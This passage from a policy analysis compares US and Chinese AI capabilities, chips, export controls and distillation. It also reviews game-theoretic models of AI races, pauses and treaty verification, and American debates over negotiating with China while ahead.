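The longer estimates are the better guide for talks about dangerous capabilities, because the governments worry about the hardest things models can do, such as cyberattacks. The Arena figure may be more useful to a company choosing a chatbot.

### Computing power, chips and use

Computing power is harder to compare, and it is a poor guide to how good a model is. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, roughly 100 times its estimate for a model that Alibaba released in the same month, July 2025. Yet Epoch AI scored the two models at 147 and 145, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch AI marks the Grok figure as speculative, but the gap in computing power would still be big even if that figure were far off.

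More chips let a company do more experiments and run more copies of a model at once. As AI takes over more work, the number of copies, which test scores don't measure, may matter as much as how capable each one is.

American officials and Chinese experts largely agree that China is behind in chips. In November, Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own, as Lawder and Chiacu reported. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, said that China still has to catch up in high-end chips and in the basic design of AI systems. Yu Xiaohui, former head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, said that developers lose time adapting their models to each Chinese chip because different chips need different software.

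Chinese companies can still build competitive models on Chinese hardware. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model without any chips from Nvidia, the American market leader. Within weeks, it was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models.

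The figures most favourable to China also come from OpenRouter. American models had 76% of its traffic in September 2025, according to Huxiu, and a year later Chinese models handled about three times as much as American ones. But OpenRouter doesn't count people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, and its customers can easily switch to whatever is cheapest. The figures show that Chinese models are good and cheap enough for a lot of work, but not that they are the most capable.

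Gul thinks it may be a mistake to wait for one Chinese company to overtake OpenAI or Anthropic, because dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models and several are strong in particular fields. ByteDance's Seedance, for example, is one of the best video generators. China also leads on some measures unrelated to model quality. The Next Web (2026) reports that China files 69.7% of the world's AI patents and installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate.

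### What each side believes

Bessent's description of China as "substantially behind" fits the CAISI results better than it fits the Arena rating. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the Kimi K3 tests as proof that America still leads. By November, Bessent was also saying that American companies had to stay ahead to protect against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using.

Xi and his foreign ministry avoid ranking the two countries in their statements about the talks, but Chinese scholars are more specific. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's AI industry institute, told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and has since been two to three months behind, or about one generation of models. Yu thinks Chinese models are broadly comparable to American ones in basic abilities and better at some Chinese-language tasks, but weaker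 in difficult reasoning, tool use and original research.

China Daily, a state newspaper, supports its case almost entirely with foreign numbers, including Stanford's 2.7% and a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had fallen to about 3% by October. It doesn't mention CAISI. So each side publicises the measures that suit it, and both can cite respectable American sources.

Beijing's private view of the American lead may differ from what its newspapers print. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says that China first reacted to Mythos by suspecting American hype, or an excuse to deny it access. Later it began to worry that American companies would have powerful hacking tools while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure were exposed. A government that thought its own models were two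 months behind would have less reason to worry, so Beijing may take the American lead in cybersecurity more seriously than its public statements suggest.

The disagreement could cause trouble in negotiations. If Washington thinks it is eight months ahead and Beijing thinks the gap is two months, Washington will expect concessions that Beijing sees no reason to make. The two governments may also disagree about whether China's position will improve with time.

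### Export controls and rented chips

The most advanced AI chip that the export controls let Chinese companies buy is Nvidia's H200, which Lawder and Chiacu describe as second-tier. It needs a licence, and few companies have ordered it. Lee explains that Beijing slowed earlier purchases during an internal debate over dependence on American technology. AI companies want the chips, while security officials want China to build its own. Part of China's chip shortage in 2026 therefore resulted from its own government's decisions.

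Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. The rule the Commerce Department issued just before the Shenzhen summit is meant to stop this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule has since 19 November required a licence for advanced chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

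Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases. It expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Z.ai has already delayed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* gives the most pessimistic account. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

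As long as American companies keep improving, a Chinese company falls another month behind for every month it goes without releasing a new model. An extra six months between Moonshot's models could widen its own gap by as much as six months before the next one appears. The national gap would probably grow less, because another Chinese company may release a model in the meantime. The effect also depends on how strictly Washington enforces the rule, and it's too early to tell.

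### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work. AI companies everywhere use the technique, often on their own models, and it isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

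On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Huxiu lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The Chinese foreign ministry replied the next day that China's progress in AI came from its own scientific and technological strength, and told Washington to stop making groundless accusations. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had called distillation a standard technique in talks in July. That is compatible with the ministry's reply, but comes closer to admitting the practice.

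There is good evidence that Chinese developers distill American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. It is less clear how much distillation helps. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for China's recent gains, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. scaling01 found that the leading Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, but doesn't treat this as proof, because it is generally easier to follow than to lead.

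The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation also explains why Chinese models look better on common tests than on hard ones. Answers to ordinary questions are easy to collect in bulk, but the skill needed for a long cyberattack is harder to copy that way. A company also can't distill a model like Mythos Preview without access to it.

The dispute also affects the chip controls, because a developer that can train on the outputs of a rival's model needs less computing power to reach the same level. Washington and the American companies are now restricting both chips and model outputs. If the American official is right about distillation, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind during 2027. If they don't, Chinese companies' own research probably contributed more to their progress than Washington believed.

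## How could being ahead change a government's willingness to negotiate?

A technological lead affects both what a government can get from an agreement and what it has to give up, often with opposite effects on its willingness to negotiate. The leading side has more to offer and can more easily go without a deal, but it may have to give up more under a limit on AI capabilities. If the limit would preserve its lead, the trailing side has a reason to refuse.

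### When a deal is worth accepting

An agreement that makes a disaster less likely is worth accepting for a country if r × D is greater than c, where r is the reduction in the probability of the disaster, D is the damage it would do to the country, and c is the advantage the country gives up by agreeing. Each government uses its own estimates, and they reach a deal only if each expects to gain from it.

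In an invented example, a disaster would do 100 units of damage to each country, and a capability limit would cut the chance of it from 10% to 4%. The limit is worth 0.06 × 100 = 6 units to each side, so a leading side that would give up an advantage worth 4 accepts. If it believes the limit would cut the risk by only 3 percentage points, the limit is worth 3 and it refuses, even though its lead is the same. An incident channel might be worth only 1 to each side, but both would accept it if its drawbacks amounted to 0.2 for each. They would still accept if the lead were twice as large, because those drawbacks would hardly change.

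The cost of a capability limit does depend on the lead, and also on what the limit does to the gap. Under a common ceiling, both sides may build up to the same level, so the trailing side can draw even. Under a freeze, both stop where they are and the gap stays. The numbers in this table are invented too:

| Agreement | Worth to each side | Cost to leading side | Cost to trailing side | Outcome |
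| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident channel, any lead | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Both accept |
| Common ceiling, small lead | 6 | 4 | 1 | Both accept |
| Common ceiling, large lead | 6 | 9 | 1 | Leading side refuses |
| Freeze, small lead | 6 | 1 | 3 | Both accept |
| Freeze, large lead | 6 | 1 | 8 | Trailing side refuses |

When the lead is small, both sides can accept either a common ceiling or a freeze at current levels. When it is large, the leading side rejects the ceiling, which would erase its advantage, and the trailing side rejects the freeze, which would keep it behind.

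These sums assume that both sides keep the agreement. Suppose the leading side that gives up 4 thinks its rival is 60% likely to comply, and that the limit has no benefit if the rival cheats. The expected value of the limit falls from 6 to 3.6, which is less than 4, so the leading side refuses. Better verification could reverse that decision even if the lead stayed the same.

Beliefs about the danger can matter as much as the lead. If the trailing side thought the limit would cut the risk only from 2% to 1%, the limit would be worth 1 to it, and it would turn down even the freeze with a small lead. People who favour racing to AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) because they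 think racing increases the risks and makes opponents more likely to race. So two American officials could agree on how far ahead the United States is and still disagree about whether it should sign a limit.

### What a lead can buy

In the example of a freeze with a large lead, the leading side gains 5 and the trailing side loses 2. The leading side could still get the freeze by also offering something that benefits the trailing side by more than 2 and sets the leading side back by less than 5, which is one form of leverage. Washington could offer looser export controls or its knowledge of how to test dangerous models. Offering chips would be awkward, though, because they would make it easier for China to break the freeze later.

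*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the trailing side agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leading side shares other technical discoveries in exchange. The pact can enforce itself, since either side can stop cooperating if the other does. But when the rewards of being first are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. One likely reason is that a side barely ahead has little to teach, while a side far ahead would have to share a great deal to make second place attractive. If so, a bigger lead helps negotiation only up to a point.

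Leverage also affects what the leading side seeks from talks. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims of arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that policymakers have usually pursued several of them together. A government seeking advantage may be very willing to talk, but mainly about limiting whatever its rival does best. So a government can be willing to negotiate without being willing to accept limits on itself, and Bessent's remark is about willingness to negotiate.

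Bargaining power can delay a deal. The political scientist James Fearon argued in a 1998 article that when governments expect an agreement to last a long time, each has more reason to hold out for better terms. A government that expects its lead to grow would have another reason to wait.

### Staying in second place

A government that is ahead may still accept a limit, because a limit can protect its lead. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that even people who believe in nuclear superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. If two countries can agree to stop building at a ratio that keeps one of them ahead, the leading country saves the cost of continuing the race, and the resistance comes from the country that is behind.

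*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model in which two states can either race towards superintelligence or pause. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. One state may be more capable than the other, which makes it more likely to win when both make the same choice. Even if both pause, one of them still reaches superintelligence eventually, with full safety precautions, and it is probably the one that was ahead.

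If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

C is the harm from losing control of the AI, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A racing state has safety level s, which is 0.85 here, and B measures how much racing improves its chances against a state that has paused. The last term, q, is the probability that the rival wins if both states pause, and it is the only term that differs between the two states.

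In one example, Roussel and colleagues use W = 1 and moderate uncertainty about the technology, which makes the condition roughly C ≥ 3.5q − 1. Two equal states each have q = 0.5, so both will join a pause if C is at least 0.76. If one state instead has a 75% chance of winning, its threshold drops below zero, so it would join the pause even if a catastrophe were no worse than losing the race. The trailing state's threshold rises to about 1.6.

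In Roussel and colleagues' model, a technological gap makes the leading side readier to pause and the trailing side less ready. If C is low, two nearly equal states both race, because each is tempted to cut corners and sprint. But a mutual pause needs both states, and the trailing side's threshold for pausing is lowest when the two are level. This is evidence for the view that parity helps agreements on limits, at least if the two sides agree about the danger. It is also evidence against the idea that America's lead makes China more willing to negotiate, although the model covers only a halt to superintelligence, not measures such as an incident channel. Roussel and colleagues also assume a single decision with no later moves, and treat each state as one rational actor.

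### When power may shift

In his best-known article, from 1995, Fearon asks why countries fight when war is so destructive that some settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A country that is getting stronger can promise to respect today's terms, but nothing forces it to keep the promise once it could get better ones. Robert Powell extended the argument in 2006, showing that large, rapid shifts in power can cause many kinds of bargaining to break down for this reason.

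The expected lead may matter more than the present one. If Washington expects China to catch up, it has a reason to settle rules now, while it can still influence them, but also a reason to doubt that China will keep them later. If American AI speeds up American AI research and the lead grows, Beijing has reason to doubt that Washington will keep them. Each government could also expect its own position to improve, in which case both would rather wait, and the current gap would be a poor guide to their willingness to negotiate.

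A government risks less by agreeing to exchange warnings than by agreeing to limit capabilities. If the other side stops sending warnings, the government loses only the warnings it would have received. But if it keeps to a capability limit while the other side cheats, it may permanently lose its position.

*Agreements Have a Clock* shows that a limit on AI can weaken over time even when neither side's AI visibly improves. In its main example, the trailing country is six months behind when both countries pause. If it secretly resumes on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its original lag because 81% of its progress had come from absorbing the leader's advances, and there is less to absorb as the gap closes. But because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, a secret programme started after one year could catch up in 8.6 months, and one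 started after two years could do so in 5.7 months.

When countries have less time to respond, each must pay for closer monitoring. In the example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

The example assumes that the two countries would share control equally after an open race. If the leading country could expect 55% instead, the agreement would last only about 11 months, and at 60% about three months. The leading country's stronger bargaining position leaves the trailing country with less to gain from cooperating, so it is more tempted to cheat. A lead in months works in the other direction, because it gives the leading country more time to catch cheating. The example is useful for showing these opposing effects, but the durations depend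 on payoffs chosen for illustration and are not a forecast for a US-China treaty.

### How the size of the gap affects risk-taking

Other researchers have modelled the race itself, usually without including negotiation. In these models, each side chooses how much safety to sacrifice for a better chance of winning, and the results show when one side would have reason to want the other to show restraint.

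*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest of these models, in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. It then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

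Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leading team is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which would then be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). Overtaking stops being worthwhile when these are equal, which gives

s = Δ / e

If enmity is 1, meaning a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and the gap is 0.3, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6. Once the gap is as large as the enmity, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

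In this model, a wider gap between teams is always safer. A team that is far enough ahead will be careful even without an agreement, so teams in a close race have the most to gain from one. The most capable team always wins in the end, and trailing teams matter only because they might overtake it.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which the trailing state has a real chance of winning. Two states gradually learn about a technology, and in each period they can deploy a version of it or wait. The most powerful version a state can build gives it the best chance of winning but also the greatest chance of causing a disaster that harms both. A state that waits may learn to get the same performance more safely, but its rival may win first. For either state, a disaster is worse than losing.

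The effect of a gap depends on the trailing state. If that state is too far behind to win by cutting corners on safety, or doesn't much mind losing, it holds back, and a gap is safer than a tie. If enmity is high and its less advanced technology works fairly well, it gambles by deploying early. Stafford and colleagues compare a state in this position to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating. The leading state may then deploy early too, to win before its rival causes a disaster. In that case, the danger falls when the trailing state catches up.

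China in 2026 seems to be a rival that could still win, since its models do well on common tasks and it trails by months. The two governments also distrust each other. These conditions would give Washington a reason to want talks while it is ahead, but a different one from Bessent's, because the danger would come partly from the lead itself. The paper doesn't recommend closing the gap on purpose. It suggests that reducing enmity through institutions that build trust may work better, since lower enmity never increases the risk in its model.

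They also found that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, the trailing state stays out of the race if its most powerful version of the technology has just over a 17% chance of causing a disaster. If safety research lowers that chance to just under 17%, both states always deploy the riskiest version they can, and the total risk jumps. So a small exchange of safety research could do harm under some conditions. A large enough improvement still lowers the risk, and so does any improvement if both states were already going to deploy their riskiest version.

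A laboratory experiment gives some evidence that trailing players take more chances. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but built up a risk to the player who chose it. The researchers attribute much of the unsafe behaviour to fear of falling behind, the opponent's choices and habits formed early in the game, rather than to a taste for risk alone. Participants had much less at stake than governments do, and their unsafe choices endangered only themselves, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both countries.

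### Knowing how large the gap is

American and Chinese estimates of the gap differ widely, but better information could make a race more dangerous. In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, a race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. For two teams with maximum enmity, and with capability able to vary twice as much as safety, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if both know each other's as well. A team that learns its rival is close cuts its safety precautions, whereas a team without that information has to choose precautions for the average case.

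Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) reached a more hopeful result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, states that learn about a rival's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically cut safety. Overall, sharing this information is safer in the model than each state knowing only its own capabilities, unless the race is so decisive that a small advantage in performance almost guarantees victory. They also warn that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into speed and too little into safety.

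An accurate measure of the gap between the United States and China could help or hurt. Convincing evidence of an eight-month US lead might let Washington slow down a little, while evidence of a six-week lead might push it to speed up, even if it made Beijing feel more equal in talks. Neither government can be completely ignorant of the gap, since companies in both countries publish models that anyone can test. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about what those companies have not released.

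Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied a race in which each side can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster becomes possible when the most advanced AI gets ahead of it. Only the leader's position affects the danger, so the leader can reduce it alone. In one equilibrium, the follower always races. The leader advances a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up.

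Whether this happens depends on the level of risk. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium, but rivals that start level cannot sustain joint restraint. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can last, and at high risk only restraint can. Restraint becomes harder if each side can hide new capabilities for a while, because a side that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. As with Claude Mythos, the strongest models can exist before outsiders can use them. The paper models competition between companies, but suggests that the results might also apply to the United States and China.

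The model supports the view that shared danger matters more than which side is ahead. It also shows why a leading side might dislike the result, because restraint may mean pausing while its rival catches up. The leader would be better off with an agreement that slows both sides than pausing alone.

Trust also affects whether rivals stop racing. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), examines two rivals who can each stop for good but are unsure whether the other is rational enough ever to stop. With little trust, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race on. In this middle range, detecting more quickly whether the other side has stopped can at first make matters worse, because each side prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough. This obstacle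 is different from the fear of losing a lead, and it can arise between equal rivals.

### What inspectors might see

A government that accepts a limit usually wants proof that the other side is complying, and that proof may reveal other things. Coe and Vaynman consider this the main reason arms control is rare. In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other can monitor it. The monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating. But if it reveals too much, the monitoring state does better by using what it has learned to attack or build up faster than by keeping the deal. If no level of access avoids both problems, the two states don't reach an agreement.

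Inspection creates another form of the commitment problem, because the inspecting side can't credibly promise to ignore a weakness it has seen. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the suspected state could allow more inspection until the other was satisfied.

This account explains some of what the great powers did between the world wars. They agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and which spies and newspapers could count, but not aircraft, because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers and only inspectors with intrusive access could tell the difference. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have shown other countries how depleted its military stocks were.

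Iraq is a harsher example. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that concealed those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Inspectors who saw enough to prove the weapons were gone would also have learned how to reach him. American officials mostly took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

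Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that opponents of arms control win the domestic argument because inspections strict enough to satisfy them would be dangerous. Their evidence comes from three quite different settings that account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. It shows that governments worried about what inspections would expose, but it is harder to prove that they would otherwise have agreed to a deal.

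AI partly resembles both the battleships and the aircraft. Large data centres are hard to hide, but the same chips can train a dangerous model or run an ordinary business service, and a finished model is a file that someone can copy. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be most intrusive for things that are small, quick to produce and similar to civilian products. They say cyber weapons, for example, are harder to limit than warships.

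The side that is ahead has more to lose from inspections that reveal technical secrets. An inspector who learned how an American company trained its best model could save Chinese developers months of work, while an American inspector in a Chinese laboratory would probably learn less. The CIA considered a similar problem in 1951, when it asked whether the United States or the Soviet Union would gain more from what inspectors happened to see, and recommended restricting inspections to protect American secrets.

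China would have its own reasons to refuse inspections, which could reveal how few advanced chips its companies have, where they got them and how much they rely on American models. Washington could use that information to tighten export controls. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspection to be riskier for a closed state, where the government controls the press and the military may run the inspected sites. China would face that risk even if it were ahead.

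A larger lead doesn't necessarily make inspection less acceptable to Washington. China would have more to learn, but a country that is far ahead can also better withstand a leak. In the first worked example, the leading side accepted a limit that gained it 6 and lost it 4. If inspectors also carried away secrets worth 3, it would lose 7 and refuse. An incident channel needs much less access because each side decides what to report, but the other side then has to take those reports largely on trust.

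## Why do Americans disagree about talking while ahead?

Most Americans who argue about the talks agree that the United States is ahead in AI, but they draw different conclusions from that. Bessent wants to negotiate from that position, while Trump is wary of any rule that might weaken it. Some former officials would talk to China regardless of who was ahead, and critics of the talks think China gains more from them. The AI company Anthropic has argued for widening the lead because talks would then go better. These views reflect different estimates of how long the lead will last, the downsides of talking, and how much danger AI poses to both countries.

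### Bessent's case for talking from strength

In his November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent argued that the two countries can compete over AI and still manage its dangers together. He said the need to manage risks would grow as the technology advanced. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that two nations could "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", though he also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about their differences. He described the wider American aim as "to de-risk, not to decouple", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), a summary of the text the Treasury released.

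Neither report quotes Bessent repeating his claim from May that the American lead makes the talks possible. In the speech, he even said the "responsibilities of leadership" belong to both nations. Trump was due to meet Xi in China nine days later, so Bessent had a reason to be polite.

Taken together, his remarks from May to November make a reasonable case that the country that is ahead should talk now and keep working to stay ahead. A criminal group with a powerful model could harm either country, so both gain from comparing safety tests and warning each other. The country that is ahead can also shape those tests and can safely share a little know-how.

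The plans in his speech don't require much strength, which weakens this case. Two equal countries would gain at least as much from comparing tests, since each would have more to teach the other. A lead would matter more if Washington wanted something that Beijing would otherwise refuse, such as safeguards on the open-weight models that Chinese companies release. Bessent's stated aims for the dialogue include no such demand.

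### Trump's case against rules

Trump told reporters in Ireland in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). If that is right, a government would be foolish to risk its lead in exchange for a rival's promise. He told the UN General Assembly the same month that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his White House summit with Xi, he posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", adding, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Roytburg quotes another line from that morning, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice.

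When a country has a small lead, even a modest rule can seem to give up much of it. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, and a new rule requires American companies to test each model for three extra months before release. If Chinese companies face no such rule, the gap between publicly available models falls to four months. The commentator Elliot Leavy makes this kind of objection to slowing down in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), where he also agrees with Trump's slogan.

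In Shenzhen, Trump said he was proud that the United States led the world in AI. He called the technology "almost completely good", but said it had "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully. Reports differ on what he opposed. According to the White House press pool, cited in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), it was "any form of robust regulation". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reports that it was "globalist" regulation. If he said "globalist", he was rejecting rules made by international bodies, and could still accept an agreement between two governments. He was rejecting much more if he said "robust", including strict American laws and any strict rule that he and Xi might agree on.

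If the bad elements Trump mentioned need careful management, the Department of Justice can't do all of it, which is a problem for his position. Prosecutors usually act after the harm, and the department has little power over a developer or a hacker in China. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, rejected the argument from competition in September when he slowed some of his company's work, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness."

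The three-month rule example also assumes that only American companies obey the rule. If both countries followed it and could check on each other, the gap would stay at seven months. Trump's argument is therefore strong against a rule that binds only Americans, or one that China could secretly break, but much weaker against an exchange of warnings, which doesn't delay any model.

### Can the administration hold both views?

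Trump and Bessent don't appear to be working against each other. Bessent said the dialogue began at Trump's direction, and in the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", EconoTimes reports. A president can support an exchange of views and an incident channel and still oppose limits on what companies build.

The two views will be harder to combine once officials work out the details. Washington can warn Beijing only about incidents it knows about, and many incidents will happen inside private companies. Some companies will report them voluntarily. If others don't, the government will need a law requiring them to report, and Trump would have to accept new regulation of the industry for the sake of his agreement with Xi.

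The planned exchange of best practices for testing models will also be awkward if American companies are free to skip the tests. But the administration is less hostile to safeguards than Trump's slogans suggest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry.

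The sharpest conflict is over Bessent's promise in May to "roll out" American best practices to the world. Trump could support this if the practices stayed voluntary and Americans wrote them. But practices that the US and China wrote together and promoted everywhere might look a lot like global regulation to other countries.

Because Trump has publicly ruled out restraint by American companies, Bessent can't easily offer it in return for restraint by Chinese ones. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that being unable to make an offer can help a negotiator, because the other side may stop asking for it. But this works only if the other side still wants the deal without that concession. China would still want an incident channel because it would give up little, but it wouldn't want a capability limit that restrained only China.

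### What Washington could learn

Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat who was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, makes a case for talks that doesn't depend on the US lead. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), she told an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July 2026 that dialogue was a matter of "self-preservation from a national security standpoint". She said talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. She asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

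This argument would still apply if China overtook the United States, and might be stronger, since Washington would then have more to learn about the best models. It also implies that the talks are useful even if they produce no agreement. Bessent's explanation is weaker in both cases.

Americans can learn a lot about Chinese AI without government talks, because Chinese companies publish many of their models and research papers. Safety is harder to study from outside. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had published results on whether its models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In talks, American officials could ask about such tests, and about how Beijing would find out that a company had lost control of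 a model.

Chinese officials can learn from the talks too, and they can read what Chu said. If they believe that Americans come to look for weaknesses to exploit, they will probably send people who know little, or have them read prepared statements. The fear that keeps governments from accepting arms inspectors could make even a conversation less useful. Washington would learn more if it asked for facts that China also benefits from sharing, such as whom to call in an emergency.

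### The case that China gains more

Critics worry that the talks could give China technology, time or standing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, expects Beijing to use the talks to catch up in technology and to refuse real constraints in the meantime.

The talks on AI could hurt the United States even if nobody reveals a technical secret. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests for the September visit, and the officials who discuss AI also negotiate over trade. Washington might relax the controls in return for soybean purchases or rare earths. Even the possibility of such a deal can weaken the controls, because allies have less reason to restrict their own companies if they expect a deal, and chip-makers have more reason to keep their Chinese customers.

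China would gain time if Washington put off new controls to protect the talks. Washington didn't do that in November. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that Trump spoke in Shenzhen only days after his government moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The talks could still delay later controls, but this case shows that Washington can tighten controls and hold a summit in the same week.

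One argument against talks is that they raise China's standing, because a dialogue between "two AI superpowers", in Bessent's phrase, treats China as an equal. Roytburg writes that Xi's language about human control lets Beijing present itself as the responsible party. But China can also do that without talks. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. If Washington refused to talk, Beijing could tell those countries that China was willing to cooperate and the United States was not.

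McGuire's objection is the hardest to answer because it concerns China's motives, which outsiders can't observe. The usual reply is that the talks should stick to subjects with little technical content. That protects American secrets, but it also limits the talks to roughly the modest results McGuire predicts.

### Widening the lead first

Anthropic published its paper on 14 May 2026, the day of Bessent's CNBC interview, and made a similar argument in more detail. It wrote that the prospects for productive engagement with China are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". In a close race, it argued, companies would feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A wide lead, it said, would relieve both pressures and give Americans more influence over safety in China.

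According to the paper, the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and disrupting distillation. Even 12 months is longer than any of the main estimates of the gap in 2026. Anthropic bases its confidence mostly on chips, citing an analysis that the Chinese company Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

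Anthropic had taken this line for some time. In January 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called for strong export controls in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025). That December, Tarun Chhabra testified to the Senate for Anthropic. He is one of the few Americans to have led official AI talks with China, having co-chaired the Geneva talks for the Biden administration. Chhabra (2025) said that the administration had not acted fast enough to extend the American lead, and called access to chips and chip-making tools "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

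Amodei's emphasis changed in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes slowing the development of AI in three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order: outside evaluators in every leading company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risks, and that companies could gain this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

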